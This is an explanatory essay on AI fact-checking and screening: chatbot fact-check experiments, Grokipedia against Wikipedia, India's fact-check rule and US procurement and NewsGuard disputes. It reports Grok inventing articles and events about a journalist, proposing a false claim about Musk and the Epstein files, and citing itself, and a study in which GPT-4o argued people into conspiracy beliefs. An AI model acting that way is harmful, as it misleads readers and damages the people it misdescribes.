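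Published prompts let outsiders compare a change in the answers with a change in the instructions, but they don't show how xAI trained the model, how the search system chooses sources, or any instructions the company leaves out. The answers in May and July were so strange that users were bound to notice. But a change that made Grok slightly more doubtful of one newspaper would look like ordinary error. To catch it, someone would have to ask the same questions several times a day, every day, to allow for random variation, and keep the answers.

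Musk publicly scolded Grok, xAI's chatbot, for citing Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog that he has sued. "Your sourcing is terrible," he wrote. His criticism doesn't show that xAI changed anything in response, but he controlled the company and could have ordered changes.

### Accurate answers that didn't help

A correct fact-check helps only if the reader uses it. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which more than 2,000 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some judged whether the headlines were accurate, while others said whether they would share them. PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines* describes the four conditions: no fact-checks, checks by ChatGPT, the same checks shown only to people who chose to see them, and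 checks written by humans.

ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but its checks didn't significantly improve people's discernment, whereas human fact-checks did. Discernment is the difference between how much people believe true headlines and how much they believe false ones.

Part of the explanation is that the 90% figure excludes the true headlines. Of those 20, ChatGPT labelled three true and four false, and gave no definite verdict on the other 13. It was correct on only 21 of the 40 headlines. People became less willing to believe true headlines that it had labelled false, and more willing to believe false ones on which its verdict was uncertain. The second effect is harder to explain, but readers may have assumed that ChatGPT would detect an obvious falsehood, and so taken an uncertain verdict as a sign that the headline might be true.

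When people could choose whether to see the checks, those who looked were more likely to share both true and false headlines. They were also more likely to believe the false headlines, but not the true ones. They may have differed from the people who didn't look to begin with, so the checks didn't necessarily cause these results.

This experiment used a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and later results are more encouraging. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading a chatbot's fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But participants' reactions differed by party when they knew that a check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

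*Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with a total of 3,978 people. Fact-checks labelled as human work and those labelled as AI-assisted both helped people distinguish true claims from false ones. So the poor result in 2024 probably wasn't due to a general distrust of AI.

*AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (LSE USAPP blog, 2025) describes an experiment by Isolde Hegemann. In September 2025 she recruited 1,450 Americans who identified as Republicans and let them react to posts in a simulated social network. She randomly varied the statement, the type of fact-check and details such as the author's name and picture. AI checks and Community Notes reduced engagement with misleading posts more than checks by independent fact-checkers did. This is useful if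 the AI is right, but the same readers might also follow it when it is wrong. Hegemann measured how people reacted to the posts, and someone can stop sharing a claim while still believing it.

### Two separate measurements

The accuracy of a checker is a comparison between its verdicts and the ground truth. Its benefit is the difference between what readers believe with it and what they would have believed without it. Suppose a reader would judge a share *r* of claims correctly alone, the checker is right on a share *a*, and the reader adopts a share *h* of its verdicts whether or not they are right. The reader then ends up correct on

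$$(1-h)r + ha = r + h(a-r)$$

The checker therefore helps only if it is more accurate than the reader, and only to the extent that the reader follows its verdicts. The table is for a reader who would be right 65% of the time without the checker.

| Checker's accuracy | Verdicts the reader adopts | Reader's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 71% |
| 85% | 60% | 77% |
| 95% | 60% | 83% |
| 60% | 60% | 62% |

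The second checker is less accurate than the first but helps more, because the reader trusts it more. The last row could represent breaking news, where the reader would have done better to ignore the chatbot. Real readers are selective about which verdicts they adopt. Even a perfect checker changes nothing if they accept only verdicts that match what they already believed, but readers who can recognise and reject weak answers will do better than the formula predicts.

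Builders have worked mostly on accuracy. Curtis, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2025), in *Veracity*, say there is much less research on turning an accurate system into one that people can rely on. Their free, open-source checker gives each claim a score from 0% to 100%, lists its sources with credibility ratings, and recommends sharing a claim only if it scores above 60%. These features might help readers decide when to trust the checker, but only tests with readers can show whether they do. *Althea* describes a trade-off between helping people reach the right verdict and helping them get better at checking claims themselves.

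### Conversations about conspiracy theories

The strongest evidence that chatbots can benefit people comes from conversations in which the chatbot answers a person's own reasons for a belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to change their minds. A control group discussed something unrelated.

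Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average and stayed lower for at least two months. A drop of that size would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, which means many participants still leaned towards the theory. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false. The experiment measured both accuracy and benefit, and the results were good on both.

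Later experiments tested why the conversations worked. Boissin and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants they were talking to an AI system and others that they were talking to a human expert. Belief fell by about the same amount in both groups, so it seems to matter little who people think they are talking to. Rand told The Wall Street Journal that the model succeeds mainly because it can produce many relevant facts and explain them clearly. If someone says that burning jet fuel can't melt steel, for example, it can reply that steel loses about half its strength at 1,100 degrees, so the beams of the World Trade Center didn't have to melt. He described a later experiment on antisemitism in similar terms.

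These results don't transfer directly to Grok's replies on X. The participants had agreed to a conversation of several rounds, mostly about old theories for which there is plenty of evidence to consult. Grok usually gives a user a short answer about something that may have happened an hour ago. Rand and Pennycook also worked on the follow-up by Boissin and colleagues, so replications by unconnected teams would be stronger evidence.

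The same method can also spread false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model argued against the theory with some participants and for it with others. A version without safety restrictions raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version produced similar results. A further conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase in belief. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote conspiracy theories, but in a commercial chatbot the company decides whether to include that instruction.

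## Two encyclopedias that use AI to screen content

Every reader of an encyclopedia sees the same article, whereas most chatbot conversations are private. Other AI systems also draw on encyclopedias for their answers. On Grokipedia, owned by Elon Musk's AI company, Grok writes the articles and decides whether to accept requested corrections. On Wikipedia, volunteers do both jobs, and machine-learning models point them to edits that look harmful.

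### How Grokipedia writes and corrects its articles

Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and now has more than six million. Musk, who considers Wikipedia politically biased, said Grok would check a source such as a Wikipedia page for what was true, partly true, false or missing, then rewrite the page accordingly (Fortune, 2025). According to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, he asked his company to start with Wikipedia's top million articles.

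Many articles are labeled "Fact-checked by Grok", with the time since the last check. Grok also wrote the articles, so it may well repeat its own mistakes, although the label suggests an independent check. PolitiFact compared articles with their Wikipedia originals and found that the new material lacked references, had citations that didn't support it, or was misleading or opinionated. The entry on the singer Feist copied Wikipedia but added that her father had died in May 2021, citing an article from 2017.

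Registered readers can suggest changes to a Grokipedia article, but no reader can edit one directly. According to Hart, in *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, the reader highlights the text, clicks "Suggest Edit" and summarises the change, optionally adding a source. Grok then approves or rejects the suggestion. Each article has a public log of suggestions and their outcomes. In the first few months, the median decision took about three minutes.

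Grok also suggests edits and then reviews them itself. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) describes a Tow Center analysis, which found that Grok was making more than three-quarters of all suggestions. It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. Some of its rejections seem sensible. For example, it proposed adding a politician's quarrel with a television host to her entry, then rejected the edit because the quarrel was a minor personal conflict. But it also suggested stating that the Epstein files had never mentioned Musk, a day after the release of files that mentioned him several times. The acceptance rates don't measure how often Grok decided correctly, because nobody independently judged the suggestions.

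### When the corrections stopped

For several months in 2026 nobody could get a correction at all. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with at least one suggested edit and found no decisions dated after late April. Renée DiResta, who also runs an AI note writer on X, had noticed suggestions waiting for more than six weeks. (She later explained the discovery to Indicator.)

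The two researchers first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they submitted a plain fact: SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Their request went unanswered, as did earlier requests from other people suggesting the same fact. A flood of spam didn't explain the delay either, because 97% of the submissions were tagged as factual updates, and Grok had approved about three-quarters of those before the freeze. The researchers also checked whether articles were changing out of sight by comparing archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April, and found no changes to the text.

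There were 13,002 suggestions waiting by August. xAI had announced nothing and didn't respond to questions from The Next Web for its article *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*. Someone with a false claim in their entry had no way to get it corrected within Grokipedia, while other AI products kept citing the site. DiResta and Robertson mention a March count of about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia by AI systems. That is only 1.4% of Wikipedia's 25 million, but these citations can still spread errors to people who have never visited Grokipedia.

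Grokipedia's public log of suggested edits was also unreliable. In March the company seems to have rewritten the whole encyclopedia, and old suggestions could no longer be matched to the passages they referred to. The log then showed many accepted edits as rejected, though their content was often still in the article. Outsiders could prove this only because the Tow Center had kept a copy of the log. That copy shows ten approved edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales, and Grokipedia later displayed nine of them as rejected.

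Updates resumed in September. ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026) reports that version 0.3, released at the end of that month, has a redesigned page of live edits. The restart was partial at first. Mynet's *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti*, a Turkish report, says that Grok accepted a video game's release date that The Verge suggested adding as a test, but the entry on Honolulu hadn't had a source check for about seven months. Teslarati's *SpaceX just combined Grok, Cursor, and X into one mega plan* (2026) reports that the company has changed its name twice since the launch, first to SpaceXAI and then, in October, to SpaceXSI.

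Corrections are therefore possible again, but many errors remain. Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, found two entries about himself, one of which gave him the career of a baseball coach with the same name. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) also complains that articles are too long and often out of date.

### Which sources Grok relies on

*Epistemic Substitution*, a study that first appeared in December 2025, compares the sources the two encyclopedias cite. For the October 2026 version, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) matched the most frequently revised articles on English Wikipedia by title with their Grokipedia counterparts. After excluding lists and articles without a substantial counterpart, they had 1,000 pairs with nearly 600,000 citations.

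They sorted every citation into one of eight types, such as academic work, journalism, government documents and user-generated content, based on the cited work rather than the website hosting it. For example, an opinion column in a newspaper counted as opinion, and a scholarly book scanned by the Internet Archive counted as academic.

A Gemini model did the sorting. On a sample of 400 citations it agreed with a Claude model 81.8% of the time. Two people then classified 200 of those. Counting only citations on which both people agreed, Gemini matched them on 99.3% where the models had agreed and on 20% where they hadn't. Weighting the two groups gives

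$$0.818\times 0.993 + 0.182\times 0.20 \approx 0.85$$

so the labels are probably right about 85% of the time, although the 20% comes from only 15 citations and the estimate leaves out the cases that people found hardest. Errors on that scale are unlikely to account for the largest differences, unless they fall very unevenly on the two encyclopedias.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Journalism | 43.5% | 30.9% |
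| Academic sources | 26.6% | about 10% |
| Citations per article | 337 | 257 |
| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 |

The average Wikipedia article in the sample has about 90 academic citations, compared with 25 on Grokipedia. User-generated content, such as tweets and personal blogs, makes up 4.9 times as large a share of citations on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. For material from think tanks and campaigning organisations, the share is 2.7 times as large. The gap in academic sources is widest in articles on history and society (36% on Wikipedia against 14% on Grokipedia) and narrower in science and technology (35% against 25%). Grokipedia adds citations at a nearly constant rate as articles get longer. Mehdizadeh and colleagues think a fixed quota would produce this pattern, though they can't tell whether there is one.

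None of this measures accuracy, because a think tank's report can be more accurate than a journal article, and the study didn't check whether the sources support the text. Wikipedia's frequently revised articles may also have stricter sourcing than its ordinary ones.

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), an earlier study, seems to disagree about academic sources. It found more academic domains among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites than among Wikipedia's. The method may explain the conflict, because a count of websites wouldn't recognise books on Google Books or the Internet Archive as scholarship. Links to those books make up about 10% of Wikipedia's citations in the newer sample.

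Grokipedia also cites itself. Mehdizadeh and colleagues counted 269 links to its own pages in 29 of the 1,000 articles, and Triedman and Mantzarlis found that it cites conversations with Grok. These sources add no support for a claim, just as the agreement of Goldman's disciples adds none.

Grokipedia's sourcing gets worse on sensitive subjects. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* reports that over half of the entries largely follow Wikipedia, while a smaller group, often on sensitive topics, has been heavily rewritten. About 6% of all Grokipedia citations are to sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable or worse, twice Wikipedia's share. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* relays the figures for controversial topics, on which 85.3% of Grokipedia articles cite at least one generally unreliable source, compared with 53% on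 Wikipedia, and nearly 22% cite a blacklisted one, compared with 2%.

Judging sources by Wikipedia's own ratings favours Wikipedia, because its editors remove sources they have given low ratings. But Triedman and Mantzarlis also used a more general measure of source quality and again found more doubtful sources on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia.

### Political slant

Musk promised an encyclopedia with less bias. The most detailed test so far, *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026), covers the biographies of 1,614 American politicians. It uses a language classifier to estimate, for each sentence, the probability that the writer supports conservatives and the probability that the writer supports liberals. A biography's lean is the average difference between these two probabilities across its sentences.

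In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, while Democrats' biographies split almost evenly. The explanation appears when the shift is plotted against how each politician voted in Congress. On a scale of ideology *x*, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative, the average shift to the right in November was

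$$0.067 + 0.227x$$

Grokipedia exaggerates the distance between the parties and also shifts positions to the right overall. A Republican at 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, while a Democrat at −0.5 moves 0.05 to the left. The shift is zero at about −0.3, which seems to be close to the average Democrat. Koch and Posztos found no sign that Grokipedia gave special treatment to Republicans in races where Musk's political fund had spent money, but the test had only 27 of them.

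The classifier can't tell taking a side from describing one. It changed its rating of a sentence about the Republican governor Mike DeWine from almost certainly not conservative to almost certainly conservative when Grokipedia introduced him as a "longstanding pro-life advocate". That description may be accurate, though it uses his supporters' term. The study is therefore better evidence that the two encyclopedias differ than that either one is wrong.

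Other comparisons mostly agree on the direction. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) examined 1,394 pairs of articles and measured more ideological bias on Grokipedia. It also describes an earlier study in which both encyclopedias mostly used left-leaning framing, Grokipedia somewhat less so. A critic who thinks Wikipedia leans left could count that difference as an improvement.

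### How Wikipedia scores edits

Wikipedia has used automation for much longer. By 2009, bots made about 16% of the edits to its English edition, mostly to undo vandalism, fix formatting and maintain links. A volunteer-run bot called ClueBot NG still reverts the most obvious vandalism automatically. In less obvious cases, the software scores the edit and an editor decides whether to revert it.

In 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, launched a scoring service called ORES. Volunteers had labelled samples of old edits by whether they damaged the article and whether the author meant well. Models were trained on those labels and on features such as added swear words, removed references and the age of the account. When someone saves a new edit, the model estimates the chance that it is damaging, and the list of recent changes can highlight the riskiest edits. An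 editor then compares the old and new text and decides whether to undo the change, repair it or leave it.

Judging good faith separately from damage matters because a clumsy newcomer and a vandal can do similar harm. In 2013 Aaron Halfaker, the computer scientist who later led ORES, and his colleagues argued that rejecting well-meant edits, partly with the help of automated tools, was one reason new editors were leaving Wikipedia.

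He and Stuart Geiger describe in *ORES* (2020) how outsiders could examine the system. The code was public, and anyone could request a score for any edit, or change a feature and see how the score changed. Italian editors kept a list of false flags and found that the model was treating "ha" as laughter, as in English, when in Italian it means "has". They didn't need to understand the model to notice this, and the developers could see from their list what to fix.

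Editors also complained that the model was too hard on people without accounts. The developers used the model to rescore the same edits as if someone else had made them, and found that being unregistered was enough to raise the score. They switched to another type of model that showed less of this bias.

Users who make a small share of the good edits can receive most of the false flags. Suppose, hypothetically, that registered users make 8,000 edits, of which 2% are damaging, and unregistered users make 2,000, of which 15% are damaging. If the model wrongly flags 1% of registered users' good edits and 8% of unregistered users', then unregistered users make 18% of the good edits but receive 63% of the false flags.

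People can be biased in the same way without a model. Nathan TeBlunthuis, Benjamin Mako Hill and Halfaker studied 23 language editions for *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2021). They compared edits that scored just above the cutoff for a flag with edits just below it, which should otherwise be similar. A flag made editors more likely to undo an edit, and the effect was largest for established contributors, whose work patrollers would otherwise tend to trust. Editors were also less likely to reverse those decisions later. So an imperfect score may make the process fairer by drawing attention to bad edits from people with good reputations.

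The Foundation has since moved its models to a platform called Lift Wing and publishes descriptions of what each is for and where it fails. Its newer models predict whether editors will revert a change. Mykola Trokhymovych and colleagues reported in *Fair Multilingual Vandalism Detection System for Wikipedia* (2023) that a model trained on 47 languages was more accurate than ORES and less biased against some groups of contributors. But if editors reverted newcomers unfairly in the past, a model trained to predict reverts can learn the same bias.

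### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

English Wikipedia restricts the use of AI to write articles much more than its use to flag content. Since August 2025 editors have been able to nominate suspected AI-generated articles for deletion without the usual week of discussion. The typical evidence is a reference to something that doesn't exist or a leftover phrase that the chatbot addressed to its user. In March 2026 the community prohibited editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article text, except to correct the language of their own writing or to translate articles from other editions, which make their own rules.

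The volunteers made these rules, and they have also overruled the Foundation. In June 2025, the Foundation paused a trial of AI-written summaries at the top of articles after editors objected.

The ban is hard to enforce, because a careful person can remove the obvious traces of a chatbot. It may also catch an editor whose own writing is stilted, who then has to convince others that they didn't use AI. But it means that a volunteer takes responsibility for each sentence, and volunteers can still use AI to look for sources.

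### One disputed sentence

DiResta's Grokipedia entry repeated a claim that her former research team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election, and she has written about trying to correct the entry. A claim like this would go through a different process at each encyclopedia.

| | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Who can challenge it | Any registered reader, by request | Almost anyone, by editing or on the discussion page |
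| Reasons needed | A summary of the change (a source is optional) | A published, reliable source for keeping the claim |
| What the public can see | The suggestion and Grok's decision | Every version, with its time and account, and the discussion |
| Who decides | Grok | Editors, by consensus |

On Grokipedia she can highlight the sentence and explain why it is wrong. One claim she flagged was corrected about two weeks later. If Grok rejects the correction, she can try again with a better argument, but Grok will again be reviewing its own sentence. The company has authority over Grok and can change the whole process, as it did in April.

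In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, the American journalist Charlie Savage (2026) reports that Grok had supported conservative criticism of him with articles that don't exist and events that never happened. After he wrote about this publicly, a reader proposed an experiment and helped him get Grok to remove most of the inventions. Someone without a blog or persistent readers might have found this harder.

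On Wikipedia, anyone could delete the sentence at once unless administrators had locked the page. The rules on living people require editors to remove damaging claims that lack a good source, and whoever wants the sentence back has to justify it. DiResta has a conflict of interest, so she should ask for the removal on the discussion page. If somebody restores the claim, the two sides argue there and can call in other editors. If they can't agree, an uninvolved editor may close the discussion by judging the arguments by Wikipedia's policies, not by counting votes.

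Wikipedia's administrators can block people and lock pages, but they have no special authority over what an article should say. New evidence can reopen a decision about an article's content. Editors can also dispute the choice of sources. Klonick, DiResta and Patja (2026), in *Grokipedia’s Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta*, discuss Wikipedia's public list of source ratings, which has no equivalent at Grokipedia. An editor who thinks a newspaper's rating is unfair can ask the others to change it.

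This takes time and knowledge of the rules, and newcomers may lose to experienced editors even when they are right. Grok's three-minute decisions were much easier for the person requesting a change. In both systems, a few people do much of the work. Thirteen users made 42.6% of human suggestions on Grokipedia, nearly 40,000 edits. For months, nobody told them that Grok had stopped reviewing suggestions.

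### The case for Grokipedia

Supporters of Grokipedia argue that Wikipedia's openness is less valuable if its editors are alike. Those editors are disproportionately Western, young, white and male, and so are many of the people who wrote their sources. David Rozado, in a 2024 report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found that Wikipedia articles tended to mention right-leaning public figures in somewhat more negative terms than left-leaning ones. This doesn't prove the articles were unfair, because the figures may have behaved differently, but it is what one would expect from biased editors.

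Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, blames its rules as well. In his *Nine Theses* (2025) he proposed abolishing the source blacklists, allowing competing articles on the same subject and replacing consensus decision-making. Whoever controls a source list does have a lot of influence. If editors rate most conservative outlets as unreliable, an article can follow every rule and still leave out what conservatives consider important.

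A language model can ignore those lists and read far more than any volunteer. Despite his complaints, Adair thinks Wikipedia could learn from how well Grokipedia finds details in obscure parts of the internet. DiResta and Robertson say many Grokipedia articles are thorough and well structured, and that an AI-assisted encyclopedia with people involved could cover more than volunteers do.

The Wikimedia Foundation has answered that Wikipedia has open policies and volunteer oversight, and that even Grokipedia needs Wikipedia to exist. Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors represent views in proportion to their support in reliable sources rather than giving every view equal space, which is why the dispute over the source list matters so much. Koch and Posztos cite research showing that articles with more revisions tend to be less slanted. That supports Wikipedia's process on popular subjects,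 but less so on the many articles that few people revise.

Sanger's criticism would justify a second encyclopedia with different editors and a different source list. It gives less support to one where a single company's model writes the articles, picks the sources and judges the complaints, because that removes the people who might notice a bias and have the power to fix it.

Still, competition from Grokipedia may have improved Wikipedia. Leung and Strumpf, whose work Mehdizadeh and colleagues summarise, studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies before and after Grokipedia's launch. After the launch, biographies with a Grokipedia counterpart got more readers and more human edits, and editing increased most where the two versions differed most. The study doesn't show that the extra edits were improvements, but this is roughly how Williams hoped competing intermediaries would work, with each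 giving the other's readers a reason to check.

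## When a government runs or steers the screening

Readers who distrust Grokipedia can open Wikipedia instead. They have less choice when a government runs or steers the screening, because it can back its verdicts with law or use contracts and investigations to pressure the companies that screen. India's government authorized one of its own offices to label statements about the government false, but the courts struck down that power.

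### India's fact-check unit

The Indian government's press office, the Press Information Bureau, has run a fact-check unit since November 2019 to counter false stories about government policies and schemes. On 6 April 2023, the government changed the rules for online platforms to let such a unit do more than publish corrections.

Gokhale (2024), one of the judges who ruled on the change, quotes the old and new wording in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India*. Platforms already had to make reasonable efforts to stop users from knowingly spreading "patently false" information. The amendment added information about "any business of the Central Government" that a government unit identified as "fake or false or misleading". This let the unit decide whether such information was false, a decision the older wording had left to platforms and courts.

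Indian law doesn't hold a platform responsible for what its users post, as long as the platform carries out certain duties. This protection is often called safe harbour. The rule put pressure on platforms because one that left a flagged post online risked losing the protection, and a court could then treat it as responsible for the post.

A platform has little reason to risk a penalty by keeping a flagged post up. Suppose the post earns it one rupee, and keeping it up carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a 100,000-rupee penalty. The expected loss is 100 rupees, so the platform does better to remove the post even if it is 99.9% sure it would win in court. The writer may care much more about the post, but the rule gave writers no hearing or appeal, as Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the IT Rules 2023* explains.

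Kunal Kamra, a political satirist, challenged the rule four days after it appeared. He argued that it would make the government both judge and prosecutor, and that satirists would censor themselves. The Editors Guild of India and an association of magazine publishers brought their own cases. The government promised not to appoint the unit while the Bombay High Court considered the cases, and extended that promise 11 times, according to the Supreme Court of India (2024).

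### How the judges disagreed

On 31 January 2024 the two judges hearing the case split, with Gautam Patel in favour of striking the rule down and Gokhale in favour of keeping it. The court referred the case to a third judge, Atul Chandurkar, who sided with Patel on 20 September. Bar and Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment* and Supreme Court Observer report the judges' reasons.

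| Question | Gokhale, who upheld the rule | Patel and Chandurkar, who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech | Platforms lose protection only over speech the constitution already lets the state restrict | The rule restricts speech for a reason the constitution doesn't allow |
| Vagueness | Platforms can ask the authorities for clarification | Nobody has defined "fake", "false" or "misleading" |
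| Equality | Online posts reach more people, which justifies stricter rules | The same statement is open to a flag online but not in print |
| Judging its own cause | A government appointment doesn't prove bias, and courts have the last word | The government judges claims about itself, and a later court case isn't enough protection |
| Chilling effect | Platforms can consult officials or add a disclaimer | Platforms will remove lawful posts to be safe |

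The free speech question depends on Article 19 of the constitution, which guarantees freedom of expression but lets the state restrict it on listed grounds, such as public order and the security of the country. Falsehood isn't one of them. Patel and Chandurkar held that citizens have no separate "right to the truth" that would entitle the state to decide what is true on their behalf. Patel (2024) didn't deny that misinformation is a problem, and begins *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* by acknowledging that digital technology has made it possible to manipulate text, pictures and video to an unprecedented extent. But in a passage quoted by LiveLaw, he said the rule amounted to censorship of what users post.

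Gokhale tried to save the rule by reading it narrowly. Under this reading, a platform loses its protection only over posts that threaten public order or fall under another listed ground, so a flag on an ordinary false statement about a tax has no legal effect. That would make the rule fairly harmless, but the unit would add little to existing law. The platform would still have to decide whether each flagged post fell under one of the grounds, and judging by the arithmetic above, it would usually remove the post instead.

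The rule's most troublesome word was "misleading", which Patel called entirely subjective. Chandurkar refused to save the rule by limiting it to fake or false information, because that would delete the word instead of interpreting it. The word matters because a government that recommended a vaccine, for example, is badly placed to judge whether the phrase "killer vaccine" is misleading.

The equality argument seems weaker. False posts can spread faster than printed articles, so a government might reasonably regulate them differently. Still, the magazine publishers could have printed a sentence safely and then had the same sentence removed from their social media accounts, which would have been an odd result.

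Gokhale's best point was that aggrieved people could go to court, which would have the final say. Chandurkar replied that this wasn't an adequate safeguard. India already had a better model in its law on blocking websites and posts for reasons such as national security. Under that law, officials must record their reasons and make reasonable efforts to find whoever posted the material or the platform hosting it, and a committee examines each request. A second committee meets at least every two months and can reverse a block. The Supreme Court upheld that system in 2015 partly because of these safeguards, none of which appeared in the fact-checking rule.

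Before his final decision, Chandurkar refused to stop the government from appointing the unit, saying the appointment would have no irreversible effects. The government appointed the Press Information Bureau's unit on 20 March 2024, and the Supreme Court suspended the appointment the next day. After Chandurkar's ruling in September, the Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024) formally struck the rule down. Gokhale, who was on that bench, joined in striking it down because the majority had decided against her.

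### The appeal, and other ways to remove posts

The government appealed 400 days late. On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the appeal but declined to revive the rule in the meantime. Hindustan Times' *SC to decide legality of Centre’s Fact-Check Unit, flags content damaging nation* reports that the judges called the question one of "paramount importance" and wanted to settle it without delay.

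The government's lawyer, Tushar Mehta, told the court that nobody intended to suppress humour, satire or criticism, according to Millennium Post's *SC urges balance while government says IT Rules not meant to curb* (2026). His assurance may be sincere, but the rules' wording made no exception for any of these, and a later government could read it differently. The Chief Justice worried about fake messages about the army and national policies, and wondered why platforms and users shouldn't share responsibility.

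Arvind Datar, a lawyer on the other side, answered that platforms could already be made to remove content within 24 hours and had removed every example the government complained of. Business Standard's *SC to hear Centre's plea against HC order striking down IT rules* doesn't report whether Mehta disputed this. If Datar is right, the 2023 rule mainly added the government's authority to decide which claims about itself were false or misleading.

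Officials can also use section 79(3)(b) of India's Information Technology Act, under which a platform can lose its protection if it doesn't quickly remove a post after an agency notifies it that someone is using the post to break the law. Singh (2026) reports in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* that officials are using this provision to force Meta and X to take down posts, with little transparency or legal recourse. Kamra has also challenged Sahyog, the government portal for sending these notices. The Bombay High Court postponed that case on 11 September 2026 without setting a new date, according to Benwal (2026) in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*.

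These notices allege that a post is unlawful, not that it is untrue, so they don't exactly replace the fact-check unit. But they may be harder to contest, because a user whose post disappears may never learn why, while a public fact-check tells readers which claim the government disputes.

A recent dispute over voter registration shows how an official fact-check can work when the agency behind it can't remove posts. After a Supreme Court hearing, the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi wrote on X that the head of India's Election Commission had changed a registration form illegally and on his own. The commission labelled the post "misleading" and gave two reasons. Hindustan Times' *‘Misleading’: ECI ‘fact-checks’ Rahul Gandhi's Form-6 allegations* (2026) points out that neither answered his main question, who had approved the form. Gandhi had also overstated his case, because the court had said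 only that it hadn't approved any change, not that the change was illegal. Readers could compare the post with the commission's reply and notice both problems. If the commission had been able to have the post removed, readers would have had only its side of the argument.

### Steering through contracts in the United States

A government can influence screening systems without running them. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a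 model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Hardly anyone would object to the first condition as a goal. The second is more contentious because the order's example of an ideology to avoid is diversity, equity and inclusion, which Trump's party opposes, and the order gives no example of one the party supports.

The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and told agencies to update their purchasing rules by March 2026. Agencies judge compliance largely from documents. A vendor has to supply its rules on acceptable use, a technical description of the model, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that break the two principles. An agency can ask for more, such as the system prompt or the results of bias tests. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor the cost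 of removing the system.

The guidance doesn't set a pass mark on an accuracy test, so two officials could read the same documents and reach different conclusions. The lack of a pass mark avoids the danger of an official answer key, but leaves vendors to guess what will satisfy the agency. Asking for system prompts is a good idea, as the hidden instruction about Musk and Trump in Grok's prompt showed, but it doesn't help the public unless someone publishes them.

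The order is much milder than India's rule. It covers what the government buys for its own use, and an agency can reasonably insist on accurate tools. It doesn't require anyone to delete a citizen's post. It could still affect people outside government if a company adjusts its model to suit federal customers and sells the same model to everyone. Researchers could test this prediction by comparing a model's answers before and after the company agreed to the terms.

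### The dispute over NewsGuard

The United States government has put more direct pressure on NewsGuard, the company that rates news websites and took part in several of the chatbot tests described earlier. Advertisers use its ratings to decide where to advertise. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, demanded many internal documents from the company. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers and others had organised boycotts of media outlets.

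Later that year the FTC allowed two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, to merge on condition that the new company didn't steer advertising away from outlets because of their politics. NewsGuard says the FTC widened the condition after Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard rating, asked for changes, and that the final version keeps the merged company from using ratings like NewsGuard's. In February 2026 NewsGuard sued the FTC in a federal court in Washington. It argues that the demand for documents and the merger condition violate its constitutional right to free speech by punishing it for its opinions.

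Competition law might apply if rival companies agreed to withhold advertising from an outlet, even if the ratings were accurate. An advertiser that bought the ratings and made its own decision did what a reader does when choosing a newspaper. NewsGuard's complaint is one side's account, but the demand and the merger condition are on record.

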